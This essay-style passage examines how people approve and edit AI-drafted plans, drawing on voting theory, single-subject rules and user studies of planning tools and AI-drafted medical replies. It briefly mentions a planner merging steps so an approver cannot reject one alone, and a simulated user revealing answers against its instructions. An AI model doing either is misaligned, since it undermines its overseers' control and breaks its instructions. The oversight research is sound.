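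The planner still chooses which alternatives to list, and it may offer poor ones, perhaps because it has misunderstood her objection. She can help by giving her reason. If she strikes B without comment because the shop cannot close during December, the planner may suggest a different brand of database. Once she explains the problem, it can suggest moving the catalogue in January.

The approver should be most careful about claims that striking one step would make others fail, because such a claim protects that step from being struck. If the planner wrongly says that the search engine needs the new database, the owner keeps B and gets 4 when she could have had 7. A simple check is to compare the lists of inputs and outputs, since if A needs B, A's inputs should usually include something that B produces. A trial run without B on a copy of the website would be more reliable.

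Step A may also depend on step B only because of how the planner designed A. The planner chose a search engine that does not read the old database, but another might. The owner should therefore ask whether any acceptable version of A would work without B, as well as whether this version does.

### When every item passes and nobody wants the result

Partial acceptance is riskier when several people vote on each item. In an example from *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, three roommates vote on whether to buy a grill, a football table and faster internet. Each most wants a particular two of the three and votes for those two.

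| | Grill | Football table | Faster internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mike | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pete | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

All three items pass. But the roommates cannot afford all three, so each of them ranks this outcome last, below buying nothing. A take-it-or-leave-it vote on the whole package would have prevented this, because everyone would have rejected it. They would then have bought nothing, though each of them would rather buy any one or two of the items.

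Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that item-by-item voting can select the package that everyone ranks last. They find that this cannot happen if people vote on the items in sequence. Once the grill and the football table have passed, for instance, all three roommates will vote against faster internet. But whichever item comes last will lose, so the person who sets the order decides what the roommates go without. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* finds that sequential votes can still produce poor packages when voters plan ahead, and that changing the order does not fully prevent this.

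In real elections, voters can choose a combination of results that few or none of them voted for. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, call it a paradox when the winning combination gets the fewest votes of any. They found an example among about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when Californians voted on 28 propositions. No ballot matched the county's results on all 28, which Brams and colleagues acknowledge is unsurprising because 28 propositions allow 268 million combinations.

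Three of the propositions, all bond issues for environmental projects, are more informative. The county's voters favoured the first and third and opposed the second, but fewer than 6% of them voted for that combination. About 26% voted for all three and 25% against all three. However, the ballots show only each voter's favourite combination. Many of those who wanted all three bonds may have been happy to get two, so these ballots are weaker evidence of a bad result than the roommates' rankings.

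A company that divides approval of an AI-drafted plan among several managers might run into the same problem as the roommates. A lone approver can also run into it by judging each step in isolation. Someone with $1,000 to spend might approve three $400 subscriptions because each seems worth the price. A group could guard against this by holding a final vote on the combined result, as legislatures usually do after voting on amendments. *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem* (Bowman, Hodge and Yu, 2014) proposes letting voters see interim results and revise their votes. Before a plan runs, approval software could similarly update the total cost and the list of broken steps each time someone strikes or restores an item.

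### How finely to divide a plan

Dividing a step in two helps only if the approver would keep one part and strike the other. Suppose the shop owner's steps are independent, and step B corrects errors in the catalogue, which is worth 1 to her, and moves it, which is worth −4. If B is a single step, she strikes it and is left with a plan worth 7. If the planner makes the corrections a separate step, she keeps them and the plan is worth 8. If the two parts were worth −1 and −2, she would strike both, and dividing them would only give her another decision to make.

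Each extra decision takes time, and reviewers who face too many may stop reading them carefully. In the first case, dividing B is worthwhile only if the owner values avoiding the extra decision at less than 1. Some steps should never be separated. For example, charging a customer's card and recording the payment should go ahead together or not at all, because either one alone leaves the accounts wrong.

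The planner usually makes the first division, since it drafts the plan and has the details of how the steps work. But it may lack information about which parts the approver would treat differently, and it could even merge one step with others so that the approver can't reject it alone. The approver therefore needs a way to ask for a finer division. In AMBIPOM, the user can split a step in two or merge several into one, by hand or with the language model's help. A user who doesn't understand the work may have to rely on that help, in which case the model again determines where the step is split.

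*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that asks for approval at two levels. It first shows the plan as a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit before accepting the whole list with one button. During the work, it asks separately for approval of high-stakes actions, such as booking a shuttle. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain language because people understand it more easily than a computer program, although a program would allow more flexible plans.

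When an action comes up for approval, the person may have information that nobody had when the plan was drafted, such as the exact price, but the system has already carried out the earlier steps. A homeowner who approves the demolition of her kitchen before seeing the price of the new one can still refuse that price, but she would be left without a kitchen. This worse fallback makes her willing to accept a more expensive plan, like the crumbling bridge in Romer and Rosenthal's account. She should therefore see the whole plan before anyone starts a step that would be hard to undo.

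She could also approve a later step on a condition, for example that the new kitchen costs less than $20,000. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* describes a similar idea for referendums, a contingent ballot on which voters say whether they want the second proposal if the first passes and whether they want it if the first fails. Two proposals need three questions, but ten would need 1,023 if each answer could depend on all the earlier results. Conditional approval is therefore practical only for the few steps where the condition matters most.

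### Single-subject rules

The single-subject rule that opponents of Utah's 2008 bill relied on is a legal attempt to limit bundling. According to CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a ‘single subject’ rule* (2024), 43 states have some version of it, two more than Brown counted. The rule is meant to prevent riders, which are unpopular provisions attached to popular ones, and logrolling, in which legislators combine measures to get enough votes. *Chaos, Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (Cooter and Gilbert, 2006) traces the idea to ancient Rome, which in 98 BC banned laws made up of unrelated provisions.

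Some argue that voters on a ballot initiative, a law proposed by citizens, need a single-subject rule more than legislators do. The rule limits each measure to one subject, which keeps out riders, or unrelated provisions. Legislators can remove a rider by amendment, or vote down the bill and expect it to return without the rider. Voters cannot amend an initiative, and if they reject it, sponsors who mainly wanted the rider have little reason to try again without it. Ballotpedia's *Single-subject rule for ballot initiatives* counts 16 states that apply the rule to initiatives and 10 that allow initiatives but have no such rule.

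It is hard to decide what counts as one subject. "Natural gas" could be one subject or several, depending on how broadly a court defines it. *The Single-Subject Rule* (2019) says the case law includes unpredictable "I know it when I see it" decisions. Arizona has a similar rule for constitutional amendments. In July 2026 a judge there blocked a measure that would have stopped public schools from supporting unions with public money and also banned all state and local governments from negotiating with unions. The judge said the part about schools would have been acceptable alone (Fischer, *Judge says anti-union ballot item unconstitutional*, 2026). Three weeks later the state's supreme court allowed a package of changes to election law to go to voters as one measure (Fischer, *Court rules proposed election-law changes can go to Arizona voters*, 2026).

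Cooter and Gilbert suggest identifying riders by voters' preferences instead of the logical relation between topics. A provision is a rider if it would not win support on its own. When the shop owner's steps are independent, this test correctly classifies B as a rider, since she would reject B alone. But she would also reject B alone when the search engine depends on it, and then B is a prerequisite. A provision should therefore count as a rider only if people would reject it even when they know which other provisions depend on it.

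A Colorado case shows how hard it can be to divide proposals that depend on each other. In 2026 several groups wanted new congressional maps for the 2028 election, which required changing the state's redistricting process. Some groups put the change and a map in a single measure, while others put them in separate measures that would take effect only if voters approved both. According to Colorado Politics' *Colorado Supreme Court* (2026), the court blocked both versions in June, holding that a measure whose effect is expressly contingent on another contains multiple subjects, as it would if the two were combined.

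The new maps did depend on the change in process. But the court noted that some voters might want to allow earlier redistricting without supporting these maps, which is a reason to let them vote on the change separately. If the separate measures had allowed the change to pass without a map, they would have given voters that choice, and the ruling would have taken it away. In an AI-drafted plan, it seems better to let one part depend on another and to state that condition clearly, so the approver knows which combinations will work.

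When a measure breaks the single-subject rule, courts must also decide whether any of it can stand. In 2024 nearly 52% of Washington voters approved Initiative 2066, a 21-page measure protecting access to natural gas. The state's supreme court struck it down in September 2026. The majority found that it covered four subjects and that no part could be saved, according to KNKX's *WA high court tosses natural gas measure approved by voters* (2026). Three justices would have removed three sections and kept the rest.

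Missouri's supreme court faced a similar choice in January, under a rule that amendments may not change a bill's original purpose. It asked whether the legislature would have passed the law without the part that broke this rule. According to KBIA's *Missouri Supreme Court strikes down law passed to keep politicians in control* (2026), the court thought this possible but required more than a "mere possibility", so it struck down the whole law.

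Striking down a whole measure because of one rider gives drafters a strong reason not to add riders, but it also denies voters the provisions they did want, sometimes years after they approved them. Removing only the rider keeps those provisions, but drafters then lose little by trying to add one. Someone reviewing an AI-drafted plan before it runs has an easier choice, because they can reject the bundle and ask the planner to list its parts separately, which usually means only a short wait.

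## What people do when they can edit an AI draft

An approver who can edit a plan still has to notice what is wrong and fix it, even when the plan lists its steps separately and shows how they depend on one another. They may make no edits, or edit the plan and leave the worst mistake in place. In studies of AI drafts, most people edit when they can, but they miss many errors and sometimes add new ones.

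### How people can change a plan before it runs

Planning tools let people change a plan by editing its steps, commenting in plain language, or both. In Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, the user can type over a step or send a message asking for a change. Mozannar and colleagues note that GitHub's Copilot Workspace, a programming tool, also offered an editable plan, while OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from web sources, asked clarifying questions first. Current versions of these products may differ.

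*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor of the same name in which a scientist works with an AI agent. The agent proposes steps, such as searching for papers and summarising them. The scientist can rewrite, add or delete steps and assign each one to themselves or the agent. They can also run one step, correct its output (for instance, by removing irrelevant papers) and then change later steps.

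Commenting on a step is a weaker right than editing it, because the planner decides the new wording and the person then has to check it. One participant in the AMBIPOM study compared asking for a new version of the whole plan to "rolling a dice". On seven-point scales, participants rated comments in the basic version of the software as taking less mental effort than direct edits (4.0 against 4.4) but matching what they intended less well (5.6 against 6.4).

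Mozannar and colleagues give four reasons for planning jointly:

- It can expose a misunderstanding before the system spends minutes or hours on the wrong task.
- The user may know something useful, for example that only the manufacturer's own site sells the right laptop charger.
- The user may be better at planning in some fields.
- Someone who has agreed to a plan may need to watch the system less closely while it works.

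The fourth reason assumes that people can tell a good plan from a bad one. If they can't, reading the plan may only reassure them.

Companies have a further reason to offer editing. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily when they could adjust it slightly. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites this work for the view that a sense of control helps people overcome their aversion to algorithms. Greater acceptance is good for people if the algorithm does better than they would. But being allowed a small change that leaves the outcome close to what the proposer wanted could also lead an approver to accept a plan they would otherwise have refused.

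### How often people edit

Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 researchers, who completed 86 steps. The researchers edited 28 steps (33%), reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four. Most steps went ahead as the agent had written them. But each researcher completed only five or six steps on average and edited nearly two, so many of the plans probably changed somewhere. Some edits came after a researcher had seen the output of an earlier step, so the 33% doesn't measure how often people change a plan before approving it.

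In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one of the six they saw. The other 17 changed none, although half of the drafts had flaws.

Seven of Magentic-UI's 12 test users changed a plan before it ran, usually to add a personal preference, and ten made changes while the system was working. Three users were disappointed that the system did not include their changes. When the system stopped to ask permission for a single action, four wanted an option besides approving or refusing. But three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had just requested.

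Everyone in these studies knew that researchers were watching them. At work, people have less time and may not care about the editing tools. They can also avoid a bad draft of a step by doing the step themselves. After the laboratory test, seven of the participants used Cocoa for a week on their own research. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the laboratory, especially writing, running experiments and deciding on the main ideas. One participant had assigned every step to the agent in the laboratory because there was no time to do any of them.

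The best field data come from medicine. Some health systems use a language model to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. Clinicians can edit the draft or write a reply from scratch, so they have the equivalent of a right to write a rival plan. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a large New York health system used the drafts only 19.4% of the time between October 2023 and August 2024. Changing the model's instructions raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The model also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, about 80% of the total, which gave staff more to read.

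*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, likewise reports low use in live trials and says that clinicians nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it. So clinicians seem to ignore most drafts and edit most of the rest.

Clinicians may have good reason to ignore AI drafts. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI drafts with the real replies. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026), the drafts often missed clinical context, and correcting them could add to the doctors' work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) explains that the team also tested drafts by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The researchers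 estimated how much editing the drafts would need but did not time anyone doing it. If correcting a draft takes longer than writing a reply, a clinician who can write their own will do so. Someone who has asked an AI system to plan unfamiliar work may not be able to write their own plan.

### When editing improves a plan and when it damages one

*Plan-Then-Execute* provides the clearest evidence on whether edits help. He, Demartini and Gadiraju recruited people online and gave them six everyday tasks, which an AI assistant would carry out in a simulation. The assistant was built on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those of 2026. Its plans were correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three. After exclusions, the study analysed results from 248 participants. About half of them could add, delete, rewrite or split steps, and the rest had to use the plans as drafted. Independently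 of this, about half could correct the assistant while it carried out the plan.

The table leaves out people who could correct the assistant later, so it isolates the effect of being able to edit the plan. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. The columns for people who could edit include those who made no edits.

| Task | First draft | Plan score, could not edit | Plan score, could edit | Correct results, could not edit | Correct results, could edit |
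|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Alarm | Correct | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Editing improved only one of the three flawed plans. The currency task required two transactions, but the draft put both in a single step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed one transaction. The tutorial had explained this limit, and participants could fix the plan by splitting the step. Even so, only about one in ten of those who could edit got a correct result.

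The right to edit lowered the average score of all three correct plans. The alarm task was to set a 7:30 alarm for every weekday and then move Thursday's to 8:00 in the evening. The draft plan was already correct, but the assistant succeeded for only 75% of those who could edit it, compared with 95% of those who couldn't. Across all 248 participants, He, Demartini and Gadiraju found statistically significant differences in plan scores for every task except the credit card payment. The differences in results were significant only for the currency and alarm tasks.

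A correct draft already has the top score, so editing can only lower it. The average effect of editing depends on how many drafts need correcting, and when the planner is usually right, people have more opportunities to do harm than good. The interface may also have caused some of the damage. Deleting a step removed all its sub-steps, and participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Some asked for an undo function. But the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, which probably makes the damage look smaller than it was.

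A good plan did not guarantee a good result either. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct the assistant as it worked got the right result about 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who couldn't. Even among people who could correct it, most missed the mistake. In the whole experiment, 235 of 717 tasks with a top-scoring plan failed.

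Being able to edit did not help people judge which plans to trust. Half of the plans were correct, so someone who trusted every plan would have been right half the time. Participants were right 50% or 51% of the time, whether or not they could edit. In the groups that could not edit, between 79% and 97% of people trusted each flawed plan. Those who could edit felt less confident about the plans and reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

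Trust in the assistant as a whole also did not differ significantly between the groups. This gives no support to the idea that editing makes people trust a system more. It is not a direct test of the 2018 result, though, because everyone had to use the assistant, while Dietvorst and his co-authors studied whether people would choose to use the algorithm at all.

Magentic-UI's evaluation suggests that human input helps more when the person knows something the planner does not. Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with a second language model playing the user. The system answered 30.3% correctly on its own. It answered 51.9% correctly with a simulated user of the same ability who had extra information about each question, including a human-written plan, and 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model but had no extra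 information.

Planning accounts for only part of this improvement, because the simulated user also helped when the system got stuck and gave an answer itself when the system had none. In the test with extra information, it supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions. It also revealed the answer, against its instructions, in about 6% of the tasks where the system gave an answer of its own. A simulated user doesn't get bored reading plans, so the test shows how much good advice can help, but not how often a busy person would give it.

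### Errors that people leave in

The number of edits alone is a poor measure of how well people review drafts. An unedited draft may simply have needed no changes, just as a proposer who expects an amendment may draft something the approver will leave alone. An experimenter can rule out this explanation by planting errors in the drafts, so that any draft that goes out unedited is a failure of review.

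PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

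The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address the errors adequately. If these ranges describe each of the four drafts separately, seven to nine doctors sent each draft unedited, and at least four more edited it without properly fixing the error. A log that recorded only whether a doctor had edited the draft would not distinguish those four from doctors who fixed the error. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

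If the approver in the base example cut a draft of 80 to 40 about three times in ten, as often as the doctors fixed the errors, and otherwise accepted it, the average outcome would be 68. The proposer would keep an advantage of 28 out of the original 40, even though the approver has an unlimited right to amend. The comparison is loose, because an excessive budget may be easier to spot than a medical error, but it shows how much the value of a right to amend can depend on the approver's attention.

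Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that they reduced mental effort. These opinions may have been reasonable for the 14 drafts without planted errors. But the drafts save effort partly by letting doctors think less about each reply, which makes errors easier to miss.

People review drafts better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was present at a consultation can compare the note with what they remember, whereas a doctor answering a portal message may have to look up the patient's history to see that a draft is wrong. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* describes clinicians correcting names, drug doses and test details, moving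 text to other sections and cutting repetition. These edits mostly fix faults in what the draft already contains.

Omissions are harder to find because the reader has to think of something that is not on the page. The worst mistake in a plan may be a missing step, such as backing up a database before moving it. A reader who checks each step in turn may approve them all without noticing that one is missing. It may help to write down a few essential steps before opening the draft, then compare the two.

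That would also reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. One *Plan-Then-Execute* participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The unedited replies to patients fit this pattern too. But people may also leave a draft alone because they are in a hurry or don't know enough to improve it. These experiments can't separate those reasons from anchoring. A better test would give people different drafts for the same task and measure how much their final plans differed. If the drafts had no lasting influence, the final plans would be equally good and equally varied whichever draft people started from.

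### Better tools and tired reviewers

A test of AMBIPOM, the prototype that displays a plan as a graph, suggests that better editing tools do not necessarily lead to better plans. He and colleagues recruited 13 people from an industrial research laboratory, most of whom used language models constantly. Each participant revised plans for eight questions, such as how many chapters the novels in a series have on average. For four questions, they had only basic tools for commenting on the whole plan and editing single steps or links. For the other four, they could also comment on selected steps, and merge or split steps with the model's help.

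Participants reached a correct answer 71% of the time with the basic tools (37 of 52) and 63% with the full set (33 of 52). The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the extra tools helped. With the full set, people made about 45 changes per task instead of 30, yet they reported less mental effort when editing the graph. He and colleagues conclude that richer tools shift the work from writing changes to checking them.

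Cocoa's results were similar. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat assistant, with a median rating of 4 instead of 3 out of 5, but their ratings of how useful the results were did not differ significantly. They spent 34% of the session reading the agent's output with Cocoa, compared with 54% with the chat assistant. Feng and colleagues welcome this as a shift from passive reading to active steering. It could also mean that people checked the output less, and the study did not measure how many errors they caught.

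In AMBIPOM, 169 of the 178 text messages people wrote to the planner gave instructions, such as to split a step in two. The other nine described a problem and left the solution to the planner, mostly when something had already gone wrong. An instruction gives the person more control, but it works only if they have correctly identified the fault. If the shop owner strikes a database move without mentioning December, the planner has no chance to suggest January. People who have less experience with language models might describe problems more often, because they would be less sure which instruction to give.

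Ten of the 13 participants inspected and tidied the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. Running a plan early works well for counting chapters, but not when the plan sends emails or spends money.

Participants also checked less as they got tired. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes. Early on, people often redid calculations by hand or looked at the results of individual steps, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. He and colleagues base this on observation and give no count of the checks, so the size of the decline is unknown. They also report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7, but the first figure is about the accuracy of language models in general and the second is about AMBIPOM's automatic merging and splitting. The study does show that people who had described themselves as habitual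 checkers, with an average rating of 5.3 out of 7, still checked less within a few hours.

Some of Magentic-UI's users accepted results they had reason to doubt. One noticed that the system was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site but decided to trust it anyway. Another, whose task was to collect every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, saw that the system had returned only five of the six and thought that was probably good enough. The second user may have been right to accept the incomplete list, since finding the last recipe might not have been worth the wait.

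He and colleagues suggest that software should do more of the checking, for example by showing exactly what a revision changed and warning when a step lacks an input it needs. Such warnings could catch a missing input late in a long session, but not a booking for the wrong hotel. Catching that kind of error depends on the reviewer's remaining attention, so it makes sense to review the costly or irreversible steps first, even if they come last in the plan. An organisation that relies on human review could also plant a few known errors in its drafts, and stop them before they take effect, to learn how many its reviewers catch in the first hour and how many in the third.

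## How an AI planner revises the rest of a plan after an edit

When an approver edits one step of a plan, other steps may no longer fit. Suppose the shop owner tells the planner to copy only product names and prices to the new database. A later step lets customers filter search results by colour, but the new database will contain no colours. The planner can respond in three ways:

- It can apply the edit literally, changing that step and nothing else. The plan then runs until the colour filter fails.
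- It can revise only the affected part, for example by removing the colour filter and leaving the sign-up form alone.
- It can generate the whole plan again. The new plan may fit together better, but it may also change the repair of the sign-up form, which the owner had already read and liked.

Applying an edit literally gives the owner exactly what she wrote, and it works well when the steps don't depend on each other. The other two responses add changes she did not write and may not have seen, so she needs to know how much the planner is likely to change and whether she has to approve the plan again.

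### How far one edit reaches

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) calculates how many steps need rechecking when one step of a plan breaks, counting the broken step and every step that depends on it, directly or through other steps. If each step is equally likely to break, the average is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *n* is the number of steps and *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other. The formula also applies to edits, and gives these results for the ten-step plans described earlier.

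| Structure of a ten-step plan | Average number of steps to recheck after editing one |
|---|---|
| Ten independent steps | 1 |
| One step that the nine others need | 1.9 |
| Two separate chains of five | 3 |
| One chain of ten | 5.5 |

For a chain, the average number of steps to recheck after an edit grows with the length of the plan, reaching 25.5 for a 50-step chain. These figures are upper limits on how many steps have to change. For example, if the owner changes how the planner moves the catalogue but the same information ends up in the new database, the search engine still works.

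### Repairing a plan or replacing it

Plan repair adapts the existing plan to the new situation, while replanning, in the narrow sense, builds a new plan from scratch. Researchers faced this choice long before language models, usually because something had gone wrong while a plan was running. According to *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014), the STRIPS robot system of 1972 already had a monitor that noticed failures and replanned, in a broader sense, to get back to the original plan.

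Fox, Gerevini and colleagues argued in *Plan stability* (2006) that a replacement plan should stay close to the old one. They called this closeness "stability", a term borrowed from control theory (*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, 2025). Their repair method preserved more of the old plan than replanning did, and found a new plan more efficiently. In one set of tests that Tewari cites, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the plan's first step, while replanning changed 66%.

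Replanning did no better at keeping accepted commitments in a recent test with travel itineraries. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable after a traveller had accepted an itinerary. They compared three methods:

- For full replanning, a language model extracted the traveller's requirements, and a solver then built a new itinerary. It did not try to keep anything from the old one.
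- Hierarchical repair used no language model. It replaced the smallest part of the trip that contained the failure, and moved to a larger part if that didn't work.
- For local editing, a language model added, replaced or deleted items in the old itinerary.

| Method | Success, one disruption | Commitments kept | Success, several disruptions | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning, best model | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
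| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editing, three models | 67.0–88.6% | 92–93% | 67.0–75.5% | 86–87% |

In the single-disruption tests, recognising that a case had no solution also counted as a success, and 125 of the 500 cases had none. The share of commitments kept is calculated only from successful revisions. In the 346 single-disruption cases that both full replanning and hierarchical repair solved, replanning made 6.8 changes on average and repair made one. With full replanning, a traveller whose museum had closed might therefore find several other bookings changed too.

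The differences in success are harder to interpret because the methods also had different computing budgets and could consider different options. The methods were also responding to disruptions rather than to edits. An edit, unlike a cancelled flight, may reveal a preference that affects other steps. If the traveller replaces a museum with a beach, a good planner might also reconsider the second museum in the plan, but a stability measure would count that change as a fault.

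### The AMBIPOM benchmark

He and colleagues tested how well a language model, GPT-4o, revises a plan when given written feedback. In addition to their user study of AMBIPOM, they built a benchmark from 200 reference plans of at least five steps each, with 50 plans for each of the four question types in that study. They introduced known faults into these plans to make 1,150 faulty versions, and wrote an instruction for undoing each fault. If a plan lacked a step, for instance, the instruction would be to add that step. The model then had to revise the faulty plan.

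Researchers compared having an AI model rewrite the whole plan with having it rewrite only the faulty part. When the model rewrote a part, the software left the rest of the plan unchanged and checked that the new part still had the right inputs and outputs. In another method, the model wrote a list of edits for the software to carry out one by one.

| Method | Revisions that the software could use | Untouched steps left unchanged | Correct answers, arithmetic plans only |
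|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole plan | 1,150 of 1,150 | 97.3–100% | 84.0% |
| Rewrite a part, seeing only that part | 1,122 of 1,150 | 100% | 54.5% |
| Rewrite a part, seeing the whole plan | 1,134 of 1,150 | 100% | 65.7% |
| Write a list of edits | 197 of 250 | 100% | 55.3% |

"Untouched steps" are those that the instruction did not ask the model to change. The range for whole-plan rewriting covers seven kinds of revision, with an average of a little over 98%. That is far more stable than the 65% for travel replanning, probably because GPT-4o had the old plan and an exact instruction, while the travel solver did not use the old itinerary. The tasks and measures also differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a planner can regenerate a whole plan and keep most of the old one.

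Partial rewriting is perfectly stable because the software never let the model alter the other steps, but this does not guarantee that those steps still work. When He and colleagues ran the revised plans, only 54.5% of the partially rewritten ones gave the right answer, compared with 84% of those the model rewrote in full. Every undamaged arithmetic plan had given the right answer, so even whole-plan rewriting failed about one time in six.

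The average hides a large difference between kinds of revision.

| Revision | Correct after rewriting the whole plan | Correct after rewriting a part, seeing only that part |
|---|---|---|
| Change a step's description | 86% | 90% |
| Assign a step to a different agent | 86% | 80% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% |
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% |

The amount of the plan that the model rewrote made little difference for the first three kinds of revision. Nearly all of the gap comes from the other two, which change how the steps connect. Adding a missing step also accounts for 26 of the 28 partial rewrites that did not fit back into the plan. Showing the model the whole plan raised accuracy to 38% on missing steps and 40% on parallel merges. Letting it change the connections at the edge of the selected part did not help, and accuracy fell to 18.7%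 when the model was given only that part.

A list of edits lets a reviewer see exactly what the model did. But a list fails if one edit refers to a step that an earlier edit has removed, and the software could not carry out 53 of the 250 lists. The 55.3% in the table excludes those 53, and counting them as wrong lowers the figure to about 44%. A better way to get a reliable list of changes may be to let the model rewrite the whole plan and have ordinary software compare the two versions.

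Arithmetic was the only type of question for which the main benchmark tested whether revised plans worked, using 50 problems and 250 damaged plans. The other three types needed web searches, and for those He and colleagues only compared the revised plan with the reference. They also ran a smaller test across all four types, using 51 plans that contained GPT-3.5 Turbo's own mistakes. A stronger model played the user and wrote the feedback. Rewriting the whole plan led to the right answer for 20 of the 51 plans, and rewriting part of it did so for one. These plans often had several connected faults, and the simulated user was poor at selecting the faulty part, so a person who knows which step is wrong might do better.

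Newer planners may also need fewer revisions. When He and colleagues gave the 200 benchmark questions to GPT-5-mini, it produced only five faulty plans. But an approver may edit a faultless plan because they want something else, and the planner still has to make the other steps fit the edit.

### One changed step in fifty

A stability of 98% means that if a plan has 50 steps the user didn't edit, a revision changes one of them on average. If each step has an independent 2% chance of changing, 36% of revisions leave all 50 unchanged. In practice the changes probably cluster, so more than 36% of revisions would leave every step unchanged, and the others would change several. Most plans in the benchmark were much shorter, so stability might be higher or lower in plans this long.

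Some of these changes will be harmless rewording, but others may not be, and the score does not distinguish a new synonym from a new email recipient. The approver is also unlikely to look for changes in a step they have already read and did not edit.

### What agent software does with an edited action

Approvers can also edit a single action just before an agent carries it out. According to LangChain's *human in the loop*, documentation for an agent-building toolkit, approvers should make such edits "conservatively". A large edit may cause the model to reconsider its approach, repeat the action or do something unexpected.

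Suppose an agent asks to email an offer to 500 customers, and the reviewer cuts the list to 50. The agent then receives a report that 50 emails were sent. If it isn't told about the edit, it may treat the other 450 as failures and try to send them. LangChain's software therefore adds a note by default, telling the model that a human reviewer replaced the action, although developers can turn the note off. In an unofficial version of Anthropic's agent toolkit, by contrast, Claude sees the result of the edited action but isn't told about the edit, according to HexDocs' *User Input*.

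Not telling the agent about an edit may do no harm if the edit only corrects a file path. If the edit expresses a decision, the agent needs to know about it, and preferably the reason for it, or its later steps may work against that decision. LangChain's warning is a reason for developers to plan for this problem, but it isn't evidence that the problem is common, because LangChain does not report how often edits cause trouble.

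An approver can also attach a comment to an approval. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* describes a coding agent that can receive such a comment before it leaves planning mode. If the comment is "yes, but keep the old search page", the approver has consented to a revised plan before the agent has written it. The agent may have several ways to follow the comment, and the approver may learn which one it chose only after it has acted.

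### Whether consent to the old plan covers the new one

With the cheaper copy of the catalogue, the owner's plan was worth 6 to her, including 2 for the sign-up form. Suppose the planner replaces the form with one from an outside company while fitting the other steps to her edit. The new form is worth −3 to her, so the revised plan is worth 1. Her approval showed that she preferred a particular plan to nothing, which doesn't mean she would accept this one.

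She may have implicitly consented to some changes. If the colour filter cannot work without colours, then removing it is arguably part of what she asked for. But the planner could also keep the filter by copying the colours too, and her edit does not show which she would prefer. Implied consent is convincing only when there is only one way to make the rest of the plan fit her edit.

If she could only accept or reject the revised plan, she would be back to take-it-or-leave-it approval. She would accept, because 1 is better than nothing, and lose 5 compared with the plan she thought she had. She therefore also needs the right to edit the revision and a way to restore the old form. The software must apply that restoration literally, so that her correction does not set off more changes.

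The approver could review a revised plan in at least three ways.

| Procedure | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-approval | Reading the whole plan after every revision | The approver skims and misses the step that changed |
| Approval of a marked list of changes | Reading the changed steps | A step keeps its wording but has a different effect |
| Approval within stated limits | Writing the limits in advance | A harmful change stays within the limits |

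Full re-approval is safest if the approver reads carefully, but it is slow. At 20 seconds a step, a 51-step plan takes 17 minutes to read. Participants in the AMBIPOM study went through about three and a half rounds of editing and running per task. At that rate, reading alone would take about an hour, and people check less as they tire.

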